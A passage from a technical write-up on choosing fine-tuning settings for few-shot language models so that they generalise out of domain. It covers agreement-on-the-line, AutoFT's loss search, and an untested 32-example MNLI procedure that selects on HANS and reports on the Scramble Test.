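For example, suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of in-domain items and 80% of out-of-domain items, and another pair agrees on 80% and 70%. The line through these two points has $a = 0.72$ and $b = -0.08$. A model that scores 85% in domain should then score about 75% out of domain.

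*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on fine-tuned language models, including 450 runs of GPT-2 Medium and the smallest OPT model. The method worked best when the runs differed in the random starting weights of a new output layer. With this variation, its estimates for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI were off by an average of 11.7% of the true accuracy, compared with about 15.5% when the runs differed only in the order or choice of training examples. On two shifted question-answering sets, the errors with random output layers were 3.5% and 6.3%.

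If true accuracy is 60%, a relative error of 11.7% is 7 points. Labelling about 30 outside items would give an equally good estimate. Few-shot runs also lack the variety the method needs, because pattern-based fine-tuning adds no output layer that could be initialised differently in each run, and the order of examples can't vary when they all fit in a single batch. Fine-tuning several different base models might supply that variety instead, since such models followed a common line on language tasks in the same experiments.

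If out-of-domain accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy along a single line for all settings, the setting with the best in-domain accuracy also has the best predicted out-of-domain accuracy. The basic method then picks the same setting as in-domain selection. It helps a user judge how far accuracy will fall, but not which setting's accuracy will fall least.

It could also fail on the data where help is most needed. If every model has learned the overlap shortcut, they all answer "Yes" on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, so agreement is 100% but accuracy is 50%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that it does not hold under some kinds of shift.

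### Searching over the loss itself

With more outside labels, a search can cover much more than the learning rate. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also searches for the loss function, which it builds from nine terms, including cross-entropy, an image-text matching loss and penalties on the distance from the original weights. It searches over the nine weightings together with the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. The learning rate can range from a hundredth to a hundred times its usual value.

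For each candidate group of settings, the method runs a short fine-tuning and scores the result on up to 1,000 labelled examples from one outside domain. After trying hundreds of candidates, it trains in full with the best one and tests the result on other domains not used in the search. Because the trial runs are short, the search adds at most 5% to the training compute on most benchmarks. Choi and colleagues' method beat the best earlier results by 6.0 points on a set of wildlife images and 1.5 points on a set of satellite images.

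Selecting from hundreds of candidates inflates the score on the 1,000 examples, but not the reported results, which come from other domains. However, the experiments used CLIP image models, and the outside examples amounted to less than 1% of the training set. To copy the method, a few-shot user would need about thirty times as many outside labels as training examples. With only 100 outside labels, a search over hundreds of loss functions would mostly find ones that scored well by chance.

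### A procedure for 32 examples

The following plan applies these results to an example in which a user has 32 MNLI pairs, 16 for each of two labels, and wants a model that relies less on shortcuts when tested on other data. The plan is untested, and its numbers are starting points.

| Data | Items | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 32 | training and a rough in-domain score |
| HANS | 100, half of them entailment | choosing the setting |
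| Scramble Test | 400 | reporting, once |
| MMLU, MATH, WildGuardTest | about 1,300 | retention |

1. **Score the untuned model first.** Run it on all the data in the table except the training pairs, with the same pattern and label words that fine-tuning will use. It counts as one of the candidates.

2. **Keep the grid small.** Three learning rates are enough, such as $3 \times 10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ when training all the weights. Put all the training pairs in one batch, warm up over four steps, then hold the rate constant for 80 epochs and save checkpoints after 10, 20, 40 and 80. With a constant rate, the checkpoint at epoch 20 is the same as the end of a 20-epoch run, so three runs cover 12 settings. A decaying schedule would need a separate run for each length.

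3. **Vary the examples as well as the seed.** Changing the random seed does little here, so train four times at each rate, leaving out a different eight pairs each time. This makes 12 short runs. Together they predict each of the 32 pairs once without having trained on it, which gives an in-domain score at no cost in labels. Its standard error is about 7 points at 80% accuracy, so use it only to discard settings that have clearly not learned the task.

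4. **Choose on HANS.** Average each setting's HANS accuracy over its four runs, and look at the entailment and non-entailment halves separately, to catch a model that has merely switched from always answering "Yes" to always answering "No". If two settings differ in correctness on 12% of the items, the standard error of the gap between them is about 3.5 points. Treat settings within that distance of the best as tied and take the one with the lowest learning rate, since low rates usually forget less. If nothing beats the untuned model, stop here.

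5. **Retrain and check retention.** Train on all 32 pairs with the chosen setting, using three seeds if the model has dropout, and measure the three retained abilities. If the fine-tuned and untuned models differ in correctness on 8% of the items, the average change has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a forgetting budget of 2 points is just about measurable. If the drop is larger, move to the next lower rate that HANS accuracy allows. A small base model that already scores at chance on these tests needs easier ones.

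6. **Report on the Scramble Test.** Don't report the winning HANS score as the result, because the best of 12 equally good settings would look about 4 points too good there. The Scramble Test also turns on who did what to whom, but with different sentences, so it shows whether the choice carries over. Adding MNLI-mismatched would cover a change of genre.

7. **Count the labels.** This procedure uses 132 labelled pairs, not 32. A fair rival is the same model trained on all 132 with settings fixed in advance, and if that model does better on the Scramble Test, the HANS pairs were worth more as training data.

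The last comparison is between the fine-tuned and untuned models on the Scramble Test. If only one of them is correct on 30% of the 400 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.7 points. A lead of less than about 5 points would be too small to show that fine-tuning helped outside its own domain.
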